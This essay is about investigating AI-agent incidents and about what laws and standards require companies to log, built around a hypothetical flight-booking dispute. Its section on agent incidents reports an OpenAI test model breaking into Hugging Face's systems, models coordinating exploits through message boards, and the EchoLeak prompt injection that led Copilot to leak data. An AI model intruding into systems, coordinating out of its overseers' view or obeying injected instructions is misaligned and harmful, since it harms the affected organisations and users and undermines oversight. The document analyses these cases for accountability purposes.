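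Paying for the trail has caused years of argument. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. In March 2026, the SEC approved a temporary model that splits the trail's cost for each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

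Later that month, the SEC approved further cuts. According to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026), the cuts should save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget, plus roughly another $19 million to $24 million. One change allows the deletion of data more than three years old. That saving is sensible for routine supervision, but the CFTC filed its complaint against Sarao almost five years after the crash. If a three-year limit had applied to the evidence in that case, much of it could have been deleted by then.

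The SEC now proposes to run the trail itself. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the agency would take over from 29 exchanges and associations, and that Congress would fund the trail instead of the industry. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same data. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

### Incidents involving AI agents

Investigations of AI incidents are much less developed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes their analysis as nascent and warns that collecting reports does not reduce risk unless someone works out what caused the incidents. In several cases, though, the company responsible has published its own account.

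**The Hugging Face breach.** During a 2026 test of its hacking abilities, an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covered OpenAI's official account in late August. OpenAI described the account as a technical report that reconstructs the agents' activity and explains why existing safeguards failed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published another report.

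Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, points out that OpenAI's report quotes almost none of the models' written reasoning, while METR's report does quote it. At least one outside organisation had therefore seen some of that reasoning. OpenAI's report also leaves out its employees' reasoning, the kind of evidence the SEC obtained through interviews.

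These omissions matter because the diagnosis is in dispute. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI mistakenly treats the problem as mostly an ordinary engineering failure. Readers of OpenAI's report can follow its account of what the agents did, but have little material to test its explanation of why they did it. OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold some of the text, for example if it would help someone repeat the attack. That would be an argument for showing it to an investigator in private.

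Mowshowitz's earlier coverage of related events also describes OpenAI models coordinating exploits through message boards while OpenAI kept training them for months. An investigator reading one agent's log at a time could easily miss such coordination, because each log would contain only that agent's side of the exchange.

**EchoLeak**, a 2025 case, involved a single agent, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a user's email. Security researchers showed that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

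*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) examines what the public advisories reveal. The advisories show that the malicious text reached the model and that Copilot's filters stopped neither the email nor the leak, but they don't show why the model complied. It may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user, or identified the text as malicious and obeyed anyway. Better labelling of outside text might fix the first problem but not the second. To investigate further, an outsider would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning, and records of how Microsoft changed its defences.

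A less agent-like case shows that more access does not guarantee an answer. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. OpenAI had its own training records and full access to the model, but it could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately, might together have caused the flattery. If so, a search for one faulty change could fail because the result depended on the combination, as with the missed $380 seat.

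### A framework for agent incidents

Ezell and colleagues propose a more systematic way to investigate such cases. They adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that runs from an organisation's practices to an individual's error. Their framework looks for three types of cause. The flight examples in this table are invented:

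| Type of cause | Where it arises | Flight case | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | The agent's training, standing instructions or surrounding software | The supplier's instructions told the agent to complete every booking | Standing instructions, change logs, records from each software component |
| Contextual factor | The task, tools or information in this particular use | The airline's page described the fare conditions unclearly | The user's request, the page as the agent received it, tool errors |
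| Cognitive error | The agent's handling of its inputs | The agent read "changes permitted" as "refundable" | The agent's inputs, written reasoning and actions |

Ezell and colleagues divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In the flight case, the agent might have overlooked the $400 limit, misread the fare conditions, decided that completing the booking mattered more than the limit, or chosen the right fare but submitted the wrong code. They stress that they use these terms to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

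The framework can assign several causes to the same incident, so it suits complicated failures better than the benchmarks that require software to name one agent and one step. It also points to different remedies, since the supplier could rewrite its instructions and the airline could clarify its fare conditions, whether or not anyone settles which cause mattered more.

The more practical part of the proposal is a list of what to keep. Ezell and colleagues ask developers, and the companies that deploy agents, to keep:

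- **Activity logs:** the complete inputs and outputs of every model and every other component, with times, identifiers and versions.
- **System documentation:** how the developer trained and built the system, and a log of what changed in each version.
- **Tool information:** what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, how the agent gained access, and what state the tool was in before, during and after use.

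The tool's state is easy to overlook. In the flight case, it would include the contents of the shopping basket just before payment. If the basket contained the $380 seat at that point, the investigator would look for what replaced it. If it only ever contained the business-class seat, the investigator would go back to the search.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that an incident report include only part of this material: redacted logs, the exact version of the model and system, and basic details of the tools. Investigators could request the rest, including access to the system when they need to rerun an event.

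Investigators would have to request logs soon after an incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. A traveller who bought a ticket in March and tried to cancel it in June would discover the problem after a 30-day log had been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer for riskier agent work, such as online purchases from a user's account.

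The framework generates hypotheses that someone still has to test. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list of causes is incomplete and that the science behind the cognitive category is immature. They demonstrated the framework on EchoLeak using only public information, so it is unclear whether different investigators with full logs would agree on the findings.

The framework also covers an incident from only one agent's viewpoint. In an investigation of the user's agent, the airline's agent would be only part of the context, like a web page or a faulty tool. To explain the purchase, an investigator would probably have to apply the framework separately to all three companies' agents and then combine the results.

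### Flight recorders and the "ethical black box"

Airliners carry one recorder for measurements such as altitude and speed, and another for cockpit sound. In 2017, the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry a similar device, which they called an "ethical black box". It would continuously record what the robot sensed and relevant parts of its internal state, so that investigators could find out why it acted as it did.

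The records that Ezell and colleagues want would serve the same purpose. All three approaches start recording before anyone knows that something will go wrong, so nobody can choose the evidence afterwards to suit their case. They also preserve both the action and its circumstances, which for an AI agent would include the messages it received and the state of its tools.

The comparison is weaker on what the records mean. An altitude reading is a measurement that investigators can check against radar. An agent's written reasoning may not describe what drove its decision, so storing it securely does not make it as reliable as an altitude reading. The evidence about a negotiation is also spread across several companies, whereas an aircraft carries its own recorders.

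The larger difference is in the institutions. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents independently of the airline and the manufacturer, and can compel them to provide evidence. The law restricts the release of cockpit recordings and keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so pilots and airlines have less to fear from giving a frank account.

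Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure system for sharing detailed data on incidents involving AI agents, and uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting what happened. Public incident databases rely largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, so they usually lack logs. Developers have the logs but may not want to publish what they find. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Regulators could also require disclosure, but they may lack the expertise to analyse the evidence.

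The flash crash investigation fell between these situations. The SEC and CFTC could obtain data that no single firm held, and they were independent of the firms they questioned. But unlike the aviation board, which does not prosecute anyone, the CFTC also brought the case against Sarao. A firm that helps such an agency reconstruct an event may be providing evidence against itself.

Copying the aviation model would not resolve the flight case either, because air accident investigators try to prevent further accidents and do not decide who should pay damages. A similar investigation might persuade the agency to relay price limits in future, but a traveller who wants $1,150 back needs evidence to use against the company responsible.

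## What records do laws and standards require?

Whether the traveller can get such evidence depends partly on what the law required the three companies to record. The broadest rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 European Union law whose strictest duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and systems that are safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

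Flight booking is on neither list, so most of the Act's record-keeping duties would probably not apply to the flight case. They could apply if the traveller wanted to pay in instalments and the agency's agent used a bank's system to check the traveller's creditworthiness. Credit scoring is listed, so the bank's system would be high-risk even if the agents around it were not.

### Logs under the AI Act

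The Act divides its duties between providers, which develop a system and market it under their own name, and deployers, which use one professionally. Five articles matter most for records:

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
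| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents and investigate them | Report within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person affected, on request | No deadline stated |

The logging duties were due to apply in August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

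A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption could last for years for ordinary software. Agents built on language models change often, so they may lose it sooner, but it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change.

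*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

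For everything else, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes, the Act does not specify which data to record. The provider of the credit-scoring system might log the time of each request, the score and any error. Article 12 does not expressly require the provider to log the customer's instructions, the terms on offer, the version of the lending policy or the reason for a refusal. An agent that exceeds its principal's limit arguably presents a risk, which would make both the limit and the breach relevant events. That reading is sensible, but the provider decides whether to adopt it, long before any dispute.

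Under the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26 limits deployers' duty in the same way. If a bank rents its scoring system and the supplier stores the logs, the bank may have no logs to keep. Authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, but the Act gives no similar right to the customer or to another company in the negotiation.

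The July amendment also gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms. The AI Office can order the providers of these systems to explain them and to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance. During an inspection, its officials can question staff and record the answers, much as the SEC questioned trading firms after the flash crash.

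An investigator could use these powers to learn reasons that the logs omit, but this would do little to help the traveller. The AI Office has five years to impose a fine, while a company may be free to delete its logs after six months. An order to retain data cannot recover logs that have already been deleted. The AI Office may also use the information only for the purposes of the AI Act, which do not include settling a refund claim.

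### Serious incidents and the right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of the incident, but it is 10 days if someone died and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

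This article focuses more on causes than the logging rules do. After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. This should help anyone who wants to replay the incident. But each provider investigates its own system, so nobody has a clear duty to explain how several companies' agents produced the incident together.

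The definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*), but an overpriced ticket would hardly qualify. The Commission's guidance on reporting serious incidents is also unfinished. The Commission released it for comment in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July amendment.

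The European Commission's *Article 86* gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A customer could invoke this right if the bank refused them credit and the refusal had such effects.

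The traveller could not invoke the right to an explanation against their own agent, even if flight booking were high-risk. The Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal purposes as a deployer, so there would be no deployer to provide the explanation.

The Act also does not link the duty to explain to the duty to log. A bank whose log holds only scores and times would have to take the "main elements" from somewhere else, perhaps a general description of its scoring method, and the customer would struggle to check the explanation. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations should cover the specific data used, the other inputs, and how the system reached its result, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights and react to it. BEUC, the European consumer federation, is a campaigning organisation, and courts may read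 the article more narrowly.

The July amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 73 and 86. However, both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems do not start until December 2027, so it is unclear how much practical effect either article has today.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, thinks this mainly refers to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR covers personal data in general, so its rights do not depend on whether a system is high-risk.

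Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company responsible normally has one month to reply.

The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer wanted to know how the agency had reached that result.

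The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that a company could describe how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the company claims that the answer contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

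If an agent is built on a language model, its own explanation after the event may not show what was "actually applied", so the company may have to rerun the agent with different data. The Court did not order companies to keep what they would need for a rerun, but a company that discards it may find it hard to give an accurate answer.

In the flight case, the right to an explanation would depend on why the agent offered business class. If the airline's agent withheld the economy seat because of the traveller's personal profile, the traveller could argue that this was an automated decision with a significant effect. The argument fails if everyone saw the same fares.

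The ordinary right to a copy of one's personal data may be more useful, because it does not require an automated decision. The $400 limit arguably becomes personal data once a message links it to a named traveller. If the GDPR applies to the agency and the agency still has the message, the traveller could request a copy and learn whether the limit had arrived. The request would not reveal the airline's seat inventory or the agency's usual commission, since neither is information about the traveller.

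### Trading records as a more detailed model

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are much more specific about what companies must record. They come from a law called MiFID II and its technical regulations. The rules do not cover flights, so the last column below is an analogy.

| Record | Who keeps it | Equivalent in the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, changes, cancellations and executions, in time order | High-frequency trading firms and trading venues | Each request, offer and purchase |
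| The person or algorithm behind the decision to trade | The same | Which agent chose business class |
| Material software changes, with their date, nature, author and approver | Firms that trade by algorithm | Which version of the agent was running |
| Calls and electronic messages about client orders | Investment firms | The messages between the agents |

Firms and venues must keep their order records for five years, and their calls and messages for five years or, if the regulator asks, up to seven. Regulators can demand all of these records, along with a description of a firm's trading strategies and the limits on its algorithms. Clients can also request the recordings that concern them, a right the AI Act does not give the bank's customer.

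When the rules took effect, they also required high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time. The agency's clock in the flight case was three minutes fast, which would not have violated any standard in Article 12 of the AI Act.

Trading records capture part of the principal's intent because markets let investors state it in their orders. An investor who will pay no more than $400 for a share can place a limit order, which records that maximum price in its own field. If the traveller's price limit had been recorded in the same way, an auditor could have compared it with the price at each stage. A wish for a refundable fare would have been harder to record this way, because airline seats come with different conditions, whereas shares in a company are much alike.

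None of the fields records the reason for an order. An investigator has to infer it from the algorithm's design, the version in use, the limits on it and the pattern of orders, as regulators did with Sarao's cancelled sell orders. This is slow, but it relies on evidence from before the dispute and does not require trusting an algorithm-generated explanation.

This approach would be hard to copy for agents in general because it relies on orders with a small number of standard terms and on a trading venue that acts as an intermediary and has information about both sides. Joining records from several venues is also expensive, as the long argument over paying for the US Consolidated Audit Trail shows. For purchases, a shorter list of mandatory fields seems feasible: the principal's limits, the accepted offer, the version of the mandate and the amount paid.

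### State laws on frontier models

The best-known new AI laws in the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require the companies that develop the most powerful models to report incidents. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Large developers of frontier models, with annual revenue above $500 million |
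| Deadline | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| Example of the harm at issue | Loss of control over a model that causes death or injury | Similarly grave incidents |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Those reasons concern why the incident meets the legal definition, rather than why the model behaved as it did. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the state will publish anonymised annual summaries.

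These laws do not bind most companies that deploy agents. A travel agency that rents a model is not its developer, no matter how many tickets its agent sells. Even if the model's developer is covered, an agent buying an unwanted business-class seat is not a critical safety incident. The laws may well produce useful evidence about dangerous models, but they do not require anyone to log ordinary negotiations.

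### What the standards add

Technical standards could supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. The main candidate is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European standard is meant to let regulators presume that a company following it complies with the AI Act. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the international standard as a final draft.

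An earlier draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), bases the choice of what to log mainly on risk. Each organisation determines which events are relevant to its system's risks, and must explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. Events that can trigger a log entry include user requests and their outcomes, unusual inputs, possible attacks and human interventions.

Under the draft, logging can also include useful information from other AI systems, for instance when one hands a decision to another, but this is optional. The draft requires a system to link related events only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. An airline that saw little risk in selling the wrong fare could therefore comply without linking its offer to the agency's request.

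The draft's introduction states that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a fair argument against a rigid list of fields, and excessive logging also slows systems down and costs money. But some needs are predictable, and anyone who builds a purchasing agent can foresee a dispute about the price limit. The duty to justify the criteria would at least let an auditor see whether the company had considered logging the limit and decided against it.

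The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a general catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must use and other organisations may adopt. It calls for audit records that include the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. Each organisation chooses how long to keep these records. None of the required fields covers the principal's goal or the reason for an action.

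NIST's work on agents may go further. In a February 2026 concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation, its cybersecurity centre asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions to a human's authorisation. These are the right questions for the flight case, but the centre was inviting comment on them, not setting requirements. A separate project to adapt the control catalogue to AI systems, including groups of agents, had not published all its planned reports by July.

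Singapore's media and technology regulator published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends giving each agent an identity linked to an accountable person or organisation, and monitoring the agent's actions with particular attention to risky ones such as financial transactions. It sets no fixed list of fields to record for a negotiation.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agreement with no legal force, recommends more extensive records. Under its auditability principle, developers should log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log its reasoning, including how it divided its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Users should be able to inspect what the agent did on their behalf, and deployers should protect the logs against tampering.

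The Consensus asks for reasons more explicitly than the other texts discussed here, though the reasoning an agent logs may not reflect how it actually decided. It also says regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This overstates Article 12, which clearly requires only that recording be automatic.

### Could a compliant firm still fail to explain the ticket?

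Suppose the AI Act's logging rules did apply to all three agents, and the companies followed them. The agency's log for the purchase might look like this invented example:

| Time | Event | Risk flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Request received from the user's agent | None |
| 10:02:14 | Request sent to the airline's agent | None |
| 10:02:40 | Offer received | None |
| 10:02:46 | Offer forwarded to the user's agent | None |

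The system recorded events automatically, and the agency could use the log to spot errors and monitor performance. If the agency kept the log for six months, it could reasonably argue that it had complied. But it might still be unable to explain the deal, because the log does not show whether the request contained the $400 limit, what the airline offered, or which rule the agency's agent used to select a fare.

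Adding the message texts would repair much of this log, but only for the agency's part. The AI Act gives each company duties over its own system and the logs it controls. It does not require the airline to copy the agency's trace identifier or to keep an offer in a form the agency can match. Three logs could therefore comply with the Act and still be as hard to join as carelessly kept ones.

The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping the trails coherent. This would work if all three agents ran on one travel marketplace, since the marketplace could assign a shared identifier and keep every message, much as a trading venue does. But in the flight case, each company directs only the next step, so no one is responsible for keeping the trails coherent.

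It would probably be better to require every company to pass on a shared identifier and keep signed copies of the messages it sends and receives than to give the job to the company that starts the task. The supplier of the user's agent has no contract with the airline and may not know which airline the agency will approach. Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft would allow shared identifiers and signed copies, but none of the regimes above clearly requires them between independent companies.

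The table below shows whether each regime requires a record of each of the four elements of an explanation. "Not specified" means that the text does not expressly require a company to record the element, though the company may do so.

| Regime and status in December 2026 | Intent | Terms | Policies | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs; apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Events relevant to risk and monitoring |
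| AI Act explanations; practical effect unclear until the high-risk rules apply | Not specified | Not specified | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The decision itself |
| GDPR; in force | Only as personal data | Only as personal data | Procedure and principles applied to the person's data | The result for that person |
| EU trading rules; in force | Client's order, including any price limit | Orders, quotes and messages | Responsible algorithm and software changes | Executions and cancellations |
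| California and New York; in force and from January 2027 | Not specified | Not specified | Developer's published safety framework | Critical safety incidents |
| ISO/IEC 24970; unfinished, contents from the 2025 draft | User requests, if relevant to risk | Not specified | Criteria for logging, but not for the agent's decisions | Request outcomes, if relevant to risk |
| NIST's control catalogue; binding on federal agencies | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Outcome of each event |
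| Singapore Consensus; voluntary | Inputs and the agent's division of its goal | Tool parameters and outputs, but no field for agreed terms | Reasoning and rejected plans, but no policy version | Outcomes of actions |

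## Does a complete record settle who is accountable?

None of these regimes requires a full record of the flight purchase. But suppose the three companies kept an accurate one anyway, containing every message, mandate, offer and policy check. The traveller could then see how a request for a refundable fare under $400 led to a non-cancellable $1,150 ticket. They would still not have their money back, and might not know who owed it to them.

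### Someone has to ask the questions

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed the definition for European government, but it also fits a dispute between a traveller and three companies.

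Suppose the traveller takes the agency to a small-claims court. The agency has to tell the court what it did, and the record supplies most of that account. The court may then ask why the agency's agent requested only business class. The log might contain a standing instruction to offer business class first, but it probably won't show why a manager wrote that instruction or whether anyone at the agency foresaw the effect on customers with low limits. A person has to answer those questions, as trading firms did when the SEC interviewed them after the flash crash. The court also needs a standard of conduct to reach a judgement and the power to order a refund.

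A log therefore supplies material only for the first part of the accountability relationship. Bovens argues that transparency is not enough for accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by a particular forum. The possibility of consequences distinguishes accountability from a voluntary release of information, even if the forum never imposes any. Consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and ombudsmen often obtain redress without formal power to punish.

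Different forums can also reach different verdicts from the same record. A court would ask whether the agency broke a contract, while a data-protection authority would ask whether it misused the traveller's personal details.

### Causal, legal and moral responsibility

Suppose the perfect record shows the following. The user's agent passed the $400 limit to the agency's agent. The agency's agent received the limit but followed its standing instruction and asked the airline for business class, with no price limit. The airline offered the $1,150 seat, and the user's agent accepted without checking the price.

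| Responsibility | Question | Flight case | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Whose actions made a difference? | The agency's request and the acceptance by the user's agent | Whether the airline would have offered a cheaper seat |
| Legal | Who must honour the ticket or pay compensation? | Depends on the contracts and the applicable law | What each company owed the traveller |
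| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Perhaps the manager who wrote the instruction | What the people involved knew and could have done |

The acceptance passes the but-for test, but so does the airline's offer, and the airline did nothing obviously wrong. A causal finding therefore doesn't establish that anyone should pay.

Legal responsibility depends on duties. If the agency promised to pass on every price limit, it broke that promise, but if it promised only to search for fares, the same log might show no breach. The law can also hold a company responsible for something none of its managers did or knew about, as when an employee injures a customer.

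Moral responsibility usually depends on evidence that no transaction log contains. For example, suppose the supplier of the user's agent found in testing that the agent overlooked price limits in one purchase out of 20, and released it anyway. The supplier's managers would deserve more blame than anyone could tell from the record of this purchase. The evidence would be in test reports and emails, which an investigator would need the power to demand.

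### How the law attributes an agent's acts

In the United States, the traveller probably could not show that they never agreed to the ticket just by pointing out that no human saw it before the agent bought it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, covers contracts formed by "electronic agents". Ohio's version, as published by Trellis, allows two such agents to form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. It leaves the content of those terms to ordinary contract law, so it would not settle what "flexible" meant.

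The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed model for national legislation in July 2024, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has no force until a country enacts it. The guide in UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Their actions belong to a person, whom Article 7 identifies in two steps:

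- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure applies.
- Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

The traveller deployed the agent, set its limit and received the ticket, so the acceptance would almost certainly count as theirs. An unexpected outcome alone would not change this, and nobody has to establish what the traveller knew or intended. Attributing the acceptance to the traveller therefore requires very little of the record and no information about the agent's reasons.

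But attribution is not the same as liability. The UNCITRAL model law leaves the consequences to other law, including rules on mistakes and consumer protection, and does not affect any claim the traveller has against the supplier of their agent.

Article 8, an optional provision, deals with unexpected actions. The airline could not rely on the acceptance if two conditions were met: the traveller could not reasonably have expected it, and the airline knew, or should have known, that the traveller did not expect it. A purchase at nearly three times the limit plausibly meets the first condition. The second depends on where the limit disappeared, which is exactly what a good record would show:

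| What the record shows | Likely position under Article 8 |
|---|---|
| The user's agent never sent the limit | The airline had no reason to know, so the traveller has to honour the ticket and pursue their agent's supplier |
| The agency received the limit but did not forward it | The answer may depend on whether the agency was acting for the airline or the traveller |
| The airline received the limit | The airline probably should have known, unless it had reason to think the limit had changed |

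The exception in the last row matters because travellers do raise their budgets. If the acceptance cited the current version of a signed mandate, the airline could check the limit before issuing the ticket and would find it much harder to claim afterwards that it didn't know the limit.

Without waiting for legislation, businesses could put the clauses drafted in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) in their own contracts. This is a working draft for the European Law Institute, which has not adopted it. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", so identical records could lead to different results depending on which definition a contract uses.

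Suppose an employer has a contract with the airline that lets its agent book fares up to $2,000, but the employer sets a tighter limit of $400 in the agent itself. The agent buys the $1,150 ticket:

| Definition of "unexpected" | Result |
|---|---|
| Outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Expected, because $1,150 is below $2,000 |
| Not reasonable for the parties to expect | Arguable |
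| Outside the parameters or objectives set by the user | Unexpected, because $1,150 is above $400 |

The last definition protects the employer best, but it could hold the airline to a limit it may never have seen. The employer could invent such a limit after regretting a purchase. An airline that accepted this definition should insist on a mandate signed before the sale.

Several of the draft's options also require the employer to notify the airline promptly if it rejects an unexpected purchase. Under one of them, an employer that fails to do so has to honour the contract, so even a perfect log would not help an employer that first read it three months later.

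### A dispute over what a chatbot told a customer

A tribunal may need to know little about an automated system to decide against the company using it, as a Canadian case shows. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling. According to a page linked in that answer, the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

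In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also rejected the suggestion that customers should check one part of the site against another.

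The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly gave them misleading information, and that they suffered a loss by reasonably relying on it. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and emails in which Air Canada admitted the words were misleading. The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal never asked why the chatbot gave the wrong answer.

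Missing records weakened the airline's case. It relied on conditions in its tariff, the document containing its contract terms, but this defence failed because it did not submit the relevant part. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the figure Moffatt remembered from a phone call.

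This approach gives companies a reason to keep good records, though perhaps not a strong one. An airline might rather lose a claim for a few hundred dollars than produce a log showing that its chatbot had misled thousands of customers. The decision also came from a small-claims tribunal, so other courts do not have to follow it.

A record of mandate and terms would have mattered more if Moffatt had sent an agent to make the enquiry. There would probably have been no screenshot, so the claim would have depended on the stored messages. A mandate to book "only if I can claim the reduced fare afterwards" would have proved that Moffatt relied on the answer, which the tribunal had to infer from Moffatt's conduct. But a full record could have helped Air Canada too. If the agent had received the correct policy at checkout and accepted it, the airline could have argued that relying on the chatbot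 was unreasonable. A court might expect more checking from software that can compare two web pages in a second than from a grieving customer, though this tribunal did not have to decide that.

### The case against relying on records

Critics of transparency doubt that better records would change much. *Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and Crawford, challenges the assumption that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. For example, the traveller with a perfect record can show the agency the message in which it received the $400 limit, and the agency can still reply that it disagrees and close the complaint. A company might even cite its open logs as proof that it is accountable, although nobody outside the company can make it act.

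*Transparent to whom* makes the related argument that people cannot hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. One traveller may be unable to interpret thousands of entries from three companies, and hiring an expert could easily cost more than the ticket. A consumer organisation that collected many similar complaints would be a better audience, but only if it could see records from more than one person.

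A recent incident in Australia illustrates the difference between having records and having a forum that can ask about them. An OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the country's healthcare system in June 2026, but the breach was not disclosed until September. Whatever OpenAI's logs contained, the Australian public could not ask about them for about three months. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee responded by asking the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

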